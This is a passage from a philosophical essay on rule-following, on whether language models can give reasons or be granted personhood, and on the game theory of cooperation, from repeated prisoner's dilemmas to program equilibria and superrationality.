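John McDowell objects that a community faces the same problem as Jones. If whatever seems right to her is right, then whatever seems right to all of us is right too, and nobody can speak of correctness in either case. Kusch borrows Donna Summerfield's reply that each member of a community can compare what seems right to her with what the others accept, so any member can be wrong even if the group cannot. This reply implies that a whole community could never misapply its own rule, which is hard to believe about arithmetic, where everyone might make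 the same slip in a long calculation. It is easier to accept about the rules of queuing, but even there it concerns only what the rule requires. Even if a community cannot be mistaken about what its code of honour demands, it can be wrong to think that anyone ought to obey it.

The sceptic's puzzle also arises for the community's dispositions. No group of people has added numbers beyond a certain size, so their shared habits fit plus and a quus-like function that differs from it only above that size equally well. Kripke foresaw this and denied that the correct answer is by definition the one most people would give. But then the community provides only occasions for people to call one another's answers right or wrong, not the missing standard of correctness.

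A lone person might have such occasions too. Blackburn compares the members of a community to one individual at different moments. If neighbours can check one another, Jones can check today's answer against yesterday's. Kusch replies that his family can browbeat him, surprise him with an argument or refuse to give in, while his past self can do none of these things, so his present self always decides. This shows that other people provide a better check than one's own records, but a person can still use those records to catch mistakes, such as an error in last month's accounts.

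A person can also discover mistakes through the physical world. Grant Gillett imagines a boy who grows up alone on an island and marks his pots of dried fruit with red dye. One day his colour vision changes, and he concludes that he has no fruit left. Later he sees an animal's blood, notices that it also looks different, and realises that the change is in his eyesight. Kusch answers that being disappointed about missing fruit is not yet understanding error, and that a boy who could reason so well must already have the concept of correctness. Where he got that concept is a fair question, but it also arises for a child among adults. A frown is only an unpleasant event until the child takes it as a correction, and it is not obvious why she could learn about error from a frown if the boy could not learn about it from an empty pot. Kusch's best answer is that adults, unlike objects, can also explain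 and argue.

Kusch holds that a person needs others who follow the same rule now. He and his wife have a rule that they go running every morning. If he kept it alone, he thinks, he would decide for himself whether a hangover excused him, and any decision he made would be correct. This is plausible for a vague private resolution, but much less so for the last survivor of a catastrophe who adds up her remaining tins of food. If she forgets to carry, her total will be lower than the number of tins she has, and it would be strange to say that she had changed the rules of addition. McGinn makes a similar objection when he suggests that a person could wake up with all her abilities intact after everyone else had died in the night.

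Philip Pettit gives other people a different role. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (2023) he asks how creatures like us could come to follow rules in the first place. A pigeon can learn to peck only at triangular doors, and a simple robot could do the same, but neither can attend to triangularity itself and try to get it right. In a thought experiment, Pettit imagines creatures who are otherwise like us but lack this ability, and argues that they would very probably acquire it in two steps:

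1. They would hunt and gather together, so they would have to think about *kinds* of plants and animals that they could seek jointly, and not only about the plant or animal in front of them.
2. They would teach one another, so when two of them classified something differently, they could conclude that at least one had gone wrong.

Pettit also explains how people follow rules without thinking about them. A cowboy who just rides behind the herd still controls its direction if he would step in when an animal strayed. In the same way, a person who acts from habit still follows a rule if a sign of error would make her stop and check. Pettit's imagined creatures come to follow rules by living together, and he offers them as a model of how human beings do it. But his story describes one likely route and does not prove that it is the only one. A person who already has the ability to follow rules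 can also keep it when the other people are gone.

### Brandom, Hegel and being held to account

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), rejects two accounts of what a norm is. The first holds that people follow a norm by consulting an explicit rule. But they would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end, as Jones found with her marbles. The second identifies a norm with a regularity in what people do. But any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, and if the norm is whatever people do, nobody can break it.

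Brandom concludes that norms exist first in how people treat one another's conduct. They accept some actions, challenge others and punish a few, and only later put what they are doing into words. He applies this particularly to speech, where a speaker who asserts something takes on a *commitment* and her listeners judge whether she is *entitled* to it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) gives his example of someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper. She ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made wholly of aluminium, and others may hold her to both. Commitments also extend to action, so a two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave does not yet understand what he has said.

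Because commitments and entitlements depend on other people's attitudes, Brandom adopts G. W. F. Hegel's idea of recognition. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel described a struggle in which one person enslaves another to win his recognition. The master is disappointed because the recognition comes only from someone whose judgement he does not respect. Recognition has to be mutual to be worth having. Brandom illustrates this with chess. I may think I am a good player, but I have that standing only if good players grant it, and I must in turn accept that they are entitled to judge.

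Critics doubt that this escapes Kripke's puzzle. People have judged only finitely many sums, and their verdicts fit both plus and quus. A person can also be wrong to treat an answer as incorrect, and somebody has to judge that too. Brandom replies with an analogy to common law. A judge who applies a precedent helps to fix what it means, and she answers to later judges, who may overturn her decision. No generation has the final say, so a whole community can turn out to have been wrong. But this works only if the later judges can also be wrong, and then their decisions have to be judged by others after them, without end.

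Even if Brandom is right that norms begin in mutual criticism, that does not show that everyone who follows a norm must have full standing among the critics. Chess needs a community of players to settle how the knight moves, but once they have, a prisoner with a rule book can move it wrongly in his cell, whether or not any player would accept him as a member of that community. Being a *good player* may be a status that others confer, but keeping to the rules does not seem to depend on their recognition.

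### Korsgaard on public reasons

Christine Korsgaard used Wittgenstein's argument to connect one person's reasons with another's in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Many moral philosophers assume that each person starts with private reasons, which have force only for her, and then struggle to show why she should care about anyone else's. Appealing to consistency isn't enough. If my pain gives me a reason to avoid it, consistency requires me to admit that your pain gives you a reason to avoid it, but I can admit that without having any reason to help you.

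Korsgaard thinks it is a mistake to start from private reasons, because reasons are public by nature. Wittgenstein had argued that a word could not have a meaning that only one person could ever grasp, because nothing would then count as using it wrongly. Korsgaard applies the same argument to reasons. A reason is an instruction to act, and the person it applies to must be able to disobey it. This takes two parties, one to lay down the law and one to obey. If I call your name in the street, I have given you a reason to stop, and if you walk on you slight me. When a victim asks her tormentor how he would like the same treatment, he can no longer hear her cries as mere noise.

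Critics such as Joshua Gert reply that "public" has two meanings. A reason may be public because other people can understand it, or because it is also a reason for them to act. Wittgenstein's argument supports at most the first, weaker meaning. A chess player can understand why her opponent should take her queen without having any reason to help him take it. Korsgaard needs the stronger meaning to show that one person's pain gives other people a reason to act.

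Her argument also gives less support than it may seem to for the view that morality needs a community. The two parties can be parts of one person, the self that reflects and the self that acts. Crusoe can therefore give himself reasons, much as he could lay down laws for himself on Kant's view. Korsgaard claims that these reasons would be open to anyone who arrived on the island.

### Whether language models can give reasons

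Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, uses Brandom's argument to deny that language models follow norms. A child learns to speak among adults who correct her and hold her to what she says, whereas a language model learns which words tend to follow which. Human feedback during later training corrects the model's output, but Sambrotta thinks this too only adjusts statistics, and concludes that the model conforms to the patterns of good reasoning without being bound by them.

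The fact that a model works statistically does not settle whether it follows rules. If Kripke is right, nothing in Jones's brain makes it true that she means plus, and her neurons would look no more rule-governed than a model's calculations do. If he is wrong, and some fact about an individual does settle what rule she follows, it remains open whether a model could have a similar feature. Sambrotta therefore has to rely on the other half of his contrast, that people treat a child as answerable for what she says and do not treat a model that way.

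That claim is central to Sparrow and Flenady's argument. They argue that asserting something means taking responsibility for it, so machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be responsible for anything. A machine may be a reliable instrument, like a parrot that squawks "red" at red things, but a person has to vouch for its output before anyone can treat it as testimony. They think that responsibility requires a being that could feel remorse and suffer punishment, and that we recognise these states in faces and bodies, so we would not know what it meant for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse.

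They add that ChatGPT lacks the concept "red" partly because it cannot stop at a red light. Machines that act have weakened this point, since a driverless car does stop at red lights. Still, nobody can hold the car itself responsible if it fails to stop. That is a good reason to want a human who will answer for the car, but it gives little support to the claim that the car cannot run a red light by mistake.

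In an earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023), Sambrotta wrote that a responsible speaker must be able to improve when others sanction its errors. He thought that machines did not meet this requirement because they cannot experience praise as a reward or blame as a punishment, though he allowed that future systems might. But adjusting to correction is a different ability from suffering from it, so a person who felt no shame could still learn from criticism where the queue began.

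*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues on different grounds that models do not say anything, because words have meaning only if a speaker intends something by them. If this is right, wider recognition would not make models' outputs meaningful, because treating a system as though it had intentions cannot give it any. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to older disagreements about what language and thought are.

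Other philosophers use Brandom's theory to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Sapience without sentience* (2026), Ryan Simonelli argues that to have a concept is to master its role in inference, and that a system could in principle do this by training on text alone. It would then understand what it said without being conscious of anything. Someone who holds this view can add that people track one another's commitments without access to one another's minds, so they could track a model's commitments too. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" has said something. For Simonelli, the answer depends on whether the model can also draw the right conclusions, such as that Lyon is not the capital.

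Muhammad tried a small test of this kind. He asked a model to explain itself, pushed it towards morally loaded words and then told it to assume a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. He concludes that people use such explanations as tools in reasoning, but that models do not yet clearly take part in it themselves. Someone who gives reasons should withdraw a refuted claim, but people often fail to do so too, and training might correct this in models. Sambrotta could not accept a better result as evidence of participation, because he thinks that behaviour alone can never show it. He grants that models already retract claims when prompted, but he calls this a simulation and would be satisfied only by a change in the model's standing.

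### Personhood as a status that communities confer

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think that communities can change that standing whenever it is useful. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants to something it can identify and address. They ask which obligations it would help to give an AI, and refuse to ask what an AI really is. They see no reason why a society must grant the whole bundle together, so an AI could, for instance, be open to sanctions without having a vote.

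Leibo and colleagues take two of their examples from law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it has caused, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognizing its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues also imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent then harmed someone, a court could seize its funds, much as it can seize a ship.

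This proposal may solve a practical problem, but it has the same weakness as the view that a whole community cannot misapply its own rule. Leibo and colleagues note that Aristotle did not regard women or slaves as persons who could take part in the city's moral and political life. If personhood is only a status that a community confers, his city made no factual error in excluding them. Leibo and colleagues can say that a different arrangement would have worked better, but most people would add that those women and slaves already had a claim to be included.

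The enslaved also show that an agent can follow norms without full recognition. They spoke the language of the city, knew its customs and could break them by mistake. A defender of Brandom can rightly reply that they recognised one another and that their masters held them to account. But the masters did so while denying that they owed the enslaved anything, so an agent can be held to account without being treated as owed anything. A court can also hold the ship liable, although a ship cannot follow any rule, so answering for a violation is not enough to count as following a norm.

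Leibo and colleagues say that a community's recognition depends on whether the newcomer adheres to its norms. If adhering means more than accidental conformity, the newcomer must be able to follow norms before anyone recognises it. In the bakery, the customers have already settled what counts as pushing in. A robot that could notice it had misjudged the end of the line, and would correct the mistake, would meet Pettit's condition of standing ready to step in. It would not need the customers to think that they owed it a place. Following a *social* norm in Bicchieri's sense would depend on the customers, because the robot would have to believe that they expected it to wait. But they can expect that of a robot without feeling any duty towards it.

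A lack of recognition by others matters more for norms that give particular parties claims on each other, such as promising. A robot can queue among people who regard it as equipment, but it can't make them a promise unless they will treat its word as binding. If they will hold only its owner to that word, the owner is the one making the promise.

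## What the mathematics of cooperation proves

Two traders who exchange parcels once and care only about their own payoffs will both send empty boxes, although both would prefer to exchange full ones. Game theorists have proved that such problems can be solved in several ways, which matters to anyone who thinks morality exists to solve them. Some solutions depend on features of community life, such as meeting the same people again, punishing offenders or keeping track of reputations, but others work between parties with no shared past.

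### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose that after each exchange the same two traders will deal with each other again with probability δ. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both traders use a strategy called *grim trigger*, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever.

If a trader goes on cooperating, she gets 3 in every round that takes place. Her expected total is

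3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she defects now, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) is no smaller than 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So the traders can sustain cooperation if the chance that they will meet again is at least 0.5. If the chance is 0.9, a trader expects 30 from cooperating and 14 from cheating. If it is 0.3, she expects about 4.3 from cooperating and 5.4 from cheating. The threat is also credible, because once both are defecting, neither can gain by being the only one to stop.

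Each trader only has to know who the other is and remember what he did, even if neither thinks the other is owed honest treatment.

The traders must not know which round will be the last. If they know that they will deal exactly 100 times, they lose nothing by defecting in round 100, so both will defect then. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they will defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the players did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), John Nash commented that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves, and that grim trigger is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

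### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is only one equilibrium of the repeated game. Both traders always defecting is another, however likely they are to meet again. The *folk theorem*, really a family of theorems, shows that there are many others. For any average payoffs that the players could achieve together, some equilibrium produces them if the future matters enough to the players and each gets more than the minimum the others could hold her to by combining against her. For the two traders, that minimum is 1 each, which a trader can always secure by defecting.

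Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose that the first trader always sends the goods, while the second sends them in odd rounds and an empty box in even ones. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. In the long run the first trader averages 1.5 a round and the second averages 4. If the chance of another round is 0.9, the first trader still does better by keeping to the pattern. In a round when the second trader is due to send an empty box, she expects about 14.2 if she sends the goods and 10 if she defects. In a round when both are due to send the goods, she expects about 15.8 if she does so and 14 if she defects. The second trader has even less reason to depart from the pattern.

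The folk theorem is therefore of limited help in explaining morality by cooperation. It shows that self-interested agents can sustain a fair arrangement without a ruler to enforce it, but also an exploitative one. The theorem also predicts little. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) proved that almost any behaviour over a finite stretch of an endless game is consistent with equilibrium. Whatever the two traders did, an anthropologist who watched them for a year could hardly refute the claim that they were in equilibrium.

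The players also have to settle on one equilibrium out of many. Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms evolved to do this for our prehuman ancestors. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006) objects that with several players, the folk theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability, so a population might not return to them after a disturbance. The theorem also does not show that a population would ever reach them.

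### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to find out which strategies do well. Each program played all the others, as well as a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The first tournament had 14 entries, and the second had about 60. *Tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was never the first to defect, retaliated and forgave immediately, and was easy to understand.

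Later researchers found that this victory depended heavily on how the tournament was set up. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) took the scores from the first tournament and divided the programs into three groups, whose winners met in a final. Over all 756,756 possible divisions, tit for tat won 11% of the time and another program won 30%. If the prize had gone to the program that beat the most opponents, tit for tat would have come last, because it can never outscore the program it is playing.

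In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%, so Axelrod's tournament might easily have had a different winner. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that would cooperate well with tit for tat, which made the field unusually favorable to it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it had been developed using machine learning.

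Mistakes also hurt tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players sends an empty box by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns cheating each other until another accident. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. In the rerun by Knight and colleagues, tit for tat lost the lead when each move had a 1% chance of going wrong, and the overall rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%.

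A tournament has a fixed list of entrants, but people can drop strategies that do badly. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated players who tended to copy others with higher payoffs and occasionally tried something random. Populations of 100 stayed at low payoffs in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 1,000 that experimented often and could remember two rounds reached the highest possible payoff in nearly every game he tried. He explains that when everyone cooperates, players can drift towards forgiving everything, which lets defectors invade, and that a large population slows this drift by keeping a wider mix of strategies.

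### The shared pasture

With more than two people, it becomes harder to say what cooperation requires. Suppose that five herders share a pasture, and that each animal is worth 120 minus the total number of animals on it. If four of the herders keep Y animals between them and the fifth keeps x, she earns

x × (120 − Y − x)

This is greatest when x = (120 − Y)/2. If all five herders reason this way and keep the same number, then Y = 4x, so x = 20. The total herd is then 100 animals, each worth 20, and the herders earn 2,000 between them. But a herd of N animals is worth N × (120 − N), which is greatest when N is 60, and the herders would then earn 3,600.

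| Animals kept | Total herd | Worth of each animal | Earnings of each herder | Earnings of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 by each herder | 60 | 60 | 720 | 3,600 |
| 12 by each of four herders, 36 by the fifth | 84 | 36 | 432 for each of the four, 1,296 for the fifth | 3,024 |
| 20 by each herder | 100 | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |

When everyone keeps 12 animals, a herder who adds a thirteenth gains 47, because she now has 13 animals worth 59 each. The other four herders lose 12 each, or 48 in total, so together they lose slightly more than she gains. This is the *tragedy of the commons*, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. The problem gets worse as the number of herders grows. A single owner would keep 60 animals, while 11 herders acting separately would keep 110 in total, and each animal would be worth only 10.

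Repetition can help here too. Suppose all five herders keep 12 animals each, but switch permanently to 20 each once anyone cheats. A herder who adds 24 animals earns 1,296 instead of 720 for one season, then 400 in every later season. Cheating brings no gain if the chance of another season is at least (1,296 − 720)/(1,296 − 400), or about 0.64.

The herders still have to decide how to divide the 60 animals. They would earn 3,600 in total whether each kept 12 or one kept all 60, so the calculation gives the best total without settling whose animals should make it up. It wouldn't help for everyone to be as self-denying as possible, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a pasture that nobody uses is not ideal either.

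### The public goods game

In the *public goods game*, the problem is getting people to contribute. Four players have 20 tokens each and decide separately how many to put into a common pot. Each player, including any who put in nothing, then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. A contributed token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group, but the player who contributed it gets back only 0.4.

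If nobody contributes, everyone finishes with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and everyone gets 32. A player who keeps her tokens while the other three contribute theirs finishes with 20 + 24 = 44, and the others get 24 each. Each player loses 0.6 tokens for every token she contributes, whatever the others do.

The players could threaten to stop contributing for ever once anyone cheats. With these numbers, the threat works if the chance of another round is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5, the same threshold as for the two traders. But the threat is much cruder in a group, because one player's cheating or mistake would end the benefits for everybody, and in a town of thousands that is bound to happen. A group would do better to punish only the offender.

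### Punishment can stabilise anything

Suppose that after each round, every player can spend 1 token to take 5 from someone else, and that all the others do this to anyone who holds back. A player who keeps her 20 tokens now gets 44 − 15 = 29, less than the 32 she would have had by contributing.

But punishing is itself a contribution to the public good. A player who leaves it to the other two saves a token and still benefits from the cooperation. If one player does this, the cheat loses only 10 tokens and finishes with 34, so cheating is profitable again. Economists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers may spread at first if they gain more privately than they lose by punishing, but they will remain fairly uncommon because cooperators who never punish can free-ride on them.

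Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, considered what happens if people also punish those who fail to punish. A player who doesn't fine a cheat saves 1 token but loses many more in fines. Once nearly everyone behaves this way, few people cheat or fail to punish, so players spend very few tokens on punishment. The arrangement can then last even in a large group.

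The words "or anything else" matter most for moral theory. If the rule in the example instead required everyone to throw 10 tokens into the sea, a player who refused would keep her 10 tokens but lose 15 in fines, so she would obey. Everyone would be 10 tokens worse off than without the rule, yet nobody could gain by defying it alone. The same fines would support any demand that costs less than 15 tokens, because their effect does not depend on the rule's purpose.

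This helps explain the harmful norms that posed a problem for the view that morality exists because of cooperation. In the communities Bicchieri describes, relatives who refuse to carry out an honour killing face ridicule and ostracism. The rule can last even if the killings benefit no one, as long as each family expects to suffer if it refuses. So the fact that a community enforces a rule, even at considerable sacrifice, is poor evidence that the rule benefits the community. Defenders of the cooperation view need another reason to think useful rules prevail, for instance that groups with useful rules outlast the others.

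The result also applies to a group in which most people already punish, and does not explain how they began to do so. *The Evolution of Norms* asks, "Why, after all, should A punish B for what B did to C?" *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) adds that people punish cheats even in one-time encounters, although earlier models suggested that such selflessness among unrelated people could last only in small groups.

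### Reputation

Refusing to help an offender takes less from the punisher than imposing a fine, because she keeps what she would have given. It can also work among people who rarely meet the same partner twice, as long as they learn how others have behaved. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*. The usual model pairs a donor and a recipient at random, and the donor can give up something to provide the recipient with a larger benefit. The recipient may never be able to return the help. But other people watch, judge whether the donor is good or bad, and take that judgment into account when she needs help.

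The simplest rule, *image scoring*, is that helping makes a person good and refusing makes her bad. Under this rule, Ann is labelled bad if she refuses to help a notorious cheat, so she has a reason to help him. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts how later theorists showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once people make mistakes. A better rule has to distinguish refusing a cheat from refusing an honest person. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through the rules that use only two labels, "good" and "bad", and found eight that keep cooperation stable. Under all of these "leading eight", helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad, but the rules differ on how to judge dealings with bad people.

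Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees about who is good. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) made the same assumption in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* and worked out exactly which norms are stable, even when people sometimes act or judge wrongly. Under this assumption, a mistaken judgment does little harm because everyone shares it.

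In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped the assumption that everyone agrees on who is good. In their simulations, each player kept a private list of who was good. Players saw most of what the others did and misread 5% of what they saw. Suppose Ann wrongly comes to think Ben is bad and refuses to help him. Carl still thinks Ben is good, so he decides Ann is bad. Then Eve helps Ann. Under a strict rule that condemns helping the bad, Carl now thinks Eve is bad too, while Ann thinks well of her. Although they all apply the same rule, Ann's mistake about Ben has led Carl to condemn Eve, who had nothing to do with it.

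Under "stern judging", which had been among the most successful rules when everyone agreed, reputations became random. Under another strict rule, everyone came to see everyone else as bad. Hilbe and colleagues then let players switch between the eight rules, always helping and never helping, according to which brought them the most benefit. Five of the eight rules could not sustain any cooperation. The most robust, "consistent standing", prevailed about 89% of the time when recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, but even then the average cooperation rate rarely rose above 65%.

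Gossip might bring people's opinions back into agreement. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that finer judgements also help, because a person with a long good record is not judged bad after one apparent lapse.

These results come closer than any others in the field to a formal account of shared recognition. A player in good standing has something like a claim on others, because anyone who refuses to help her loses standing. She is also answerable to them, since her standing depends on what she does. The simulations suggest that such recognition supports cooperation only if people roughly agree about who has it. How they treat those without it also matters. Hilbe and colleagues found that under "staying", one of the eight rules, nobody can earn a good name if everyone starts with a bad one.

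But "good" in these models is only a label that makes help more likely. The players need not believe that anyone deserves anything. The models also do not show that following a norm requires recognition from others. Ann applied her rule correctly, given what she believed about Ben, and she could keep applying it after all her neighbours had turned against her, though she would lose their help.

### Programs that read each other's code

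Computer programs can cooperate without any shared history if they can read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob each submit a program to play for them. Before choosing its move, each program receives the full text of the other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied the equilibria of this game in 2004 and called them *program equilibria*. The simplest program that produces cooperation is this:

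- If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

If Alice and Bob both submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. The same holds for Bob, so neither can gain by changing only their own program. They play once, may never have heard of each other, and cannot punish or gossip afterwards.

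Unfortunately, the two texts have to match exactly. If Bob adds a blank line to his program, both programs defect, although his intentions haven't changed. Two people who have never been in contact are unlikely to write the same text, so the program works best for those who have already agreed on it.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a repair by Barasz and colleagues and by Critch, in which each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. This sounds circular, since each program's choice depends on the other's. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb breaks the circle. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

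1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If there were a proof of it, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. The programs' formal system can establish step 2 by examining their code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both programs cooperate.
5. Both programs find this proof, and they cooperate.

Each program must search long enough to find a proof that the other will cooperate, but their source code can differ. No such proof exists for a program that always defects, so the proof-seeking program defects against it.

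Another repair is a program that cooperates outright with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain with "cooperate", so the chain eventually stops and both cooperate. A player who submits a program that always defects would get 5 with a probability of 1% and 1 otherwise, averaging 1.04, when she could have had 3.

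These equilibria require Alice and Bob to trust a mechanism instead of each other, since both must be sure that the code they see is the code that will run. As in the folk theorem, there are also many equilibria. Two programs that always defect form one. Another is a pair of matching programs under which Alice always cooperates and Bob defects half the time, because Alice gets at most 1 if she submits anything else. Alice and Bob, rather than their programs, do the reasoning. As Conitzer and Oesterheld say, this approach leaves open how an agent that has to work out its own move should think.

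### Cooperating with people who think alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that people could cooperate without communicating. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a simplified version. Twenty people receive the same letter, asking each to reply "C" or "D" without consulting the others. Replying "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, while replying "D" adds $5 to the replier's own. The letter also tells them that they all think about such puzzles in much the same way, and each cares only about her own money.

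Each person gets $5 if all 20 reply "D" and $38 if all reply "C". Hofstadter argued that since they think alike, each should expect the others to reach the same answer as she does, so she is choosing between $5 and $38. He called this reasoning *superrationality*.

Followers of *causal decision theory*, which tells people to judge an act only by what it would cause, respond that one person's letter has no effect on anyone else's. Suppose 12 of the others have replied "C". A participant then gets $24 by replying "C" and $29 by replying "D". Replying "D" gets her $5 more however many of the others replied "C", so she should reply "D".

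*Evidential decision theory* tells people to choose the act that they would be gladdest to learn they had chosen. Let p be the chance that each of the others cooperates if she does, and q the chance that each of them cooperates if she doesn't. She expects 38p dollars from "C" and 38q + 5 from "D", so she should cooperate if

p − q > 5/38, or about 0.13

The participants therefore do not have to be copies of one another. It is enough for a participant to estimate that each of the others is about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she does. A causal decision theorist will say that her cooperation is only evidence about what the others will do, and that she should not pay $5 for good news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still defend both sides.

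The argument for superrationality is less secure than the theorems about repeated play because it depends on a disputed account of rational choice. It may also have little practical use among people. Oesterheld, who accepts the argument, thinks people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own decisions provide. Software is a more promising case because many users may run copies of the same program, which then have to deal with each other.

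### What the players want, and what they ought to do

None of these results requires people to be selfish. A player's payoffs represent whatever she cares about, and generous people can face a prisoner's dilemma too. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units. Neither cares about the other's town. If both clean their own streets, the result is worth 30,000 units to each fund. If both fight global warming, it is worth 40,000 to each. But whatever the other fund does, each gets more of what it values by cleaning its own streets.

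Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, found that altruism can make cooperation in repeated games harder to sustain. Suppose one of the traders counts every point his partner gets as worth 0.3 of a point to himself. If she defects, he values defecting in return at 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and cooperating at 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. He would rather let her cheat him than retaliate, so his threat to defect for ever is not credible.

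The same mathematics can apply to one person making choices over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a machine that gives a patient an electric current. Every day for ten years, she can accept $1,000 to turn it up by an amount too small to feel. Accepting seems sensible each day, but by the end she would give up all the money to be rid of the pain. Her present and future selves are in much the same position as the herders. Crusoe could ruin himself with rum in the same way, one harmless glass at a time. Repetition doesn't help him as it helps the traders, because tomorrow's Crusoe cannot retaliate against today's.

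All of these results have the form "if the players want these things and believe these things, then none of them will gain by acting differently alone". Concluding what anyone ought to do requires a further premise. Someone who thinks people ought to pursue their own interests can conclude that the exploited trader ought to submit, and that the islanders who throw tokens into the sea ought to carry on. Someone who thinks people ought to make the total as large as possible can conclude that the herders ought to keep 60 animals, but would not care if one herder owned them all. A believer in fairness would reject both conclusions. The mathematics is the same for all three, so they cannot use it to choose between their premises. *Coalition Dynamics as Morality*, an internet essay, similarly doubts that game theory contains one correct morality, because the best strategy depends so much on the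 other players.

The results also guarantee nothing to those who have nothing to bargain with. Under the folk theorem, a player is guaranteed only what she could secure with everyone else against her. Neither the goat on Crusoe's island nor a baby could secure anything. If it is wrong to torment them, the reason must come from outside these results.

Even between equals, repetition can stop providing a reason to cooperate. Suppose a trader learns that his partner will emigrate tomorrow, and that nobody else will ever hear how he treated her. The chance of another round is now zero, so he does best for himself by sending her an empty box. Most people would say that he still ought to send the goods, and that he owes them to her for the same reason as last week.

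## Theories that build morality on cooperation

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would live in a war of all against all, and that they could escape it only by making agreements and keeping them. A character in the book, the Foole, grants that agreements are useful but says it is reasonable to break one whenever doing so benefits you. A trader who sends an empty box to a partner he will never meet again is following the Foole's advice.

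Hobbes replies that nobody can survive such a war without allies, and that no group would knowingly accept an ally who thinks like the Foole. A cheat can prosper only if others misjudge him, and he can't count on their mistake. If he gets away with it, he was lucky, and cheating was still a bad choice. This is good advice for anyone who runs a serious risk of discovery, but it doesn't apply to the trader, because his partner is leaving and nobody else will ever hear what he did.

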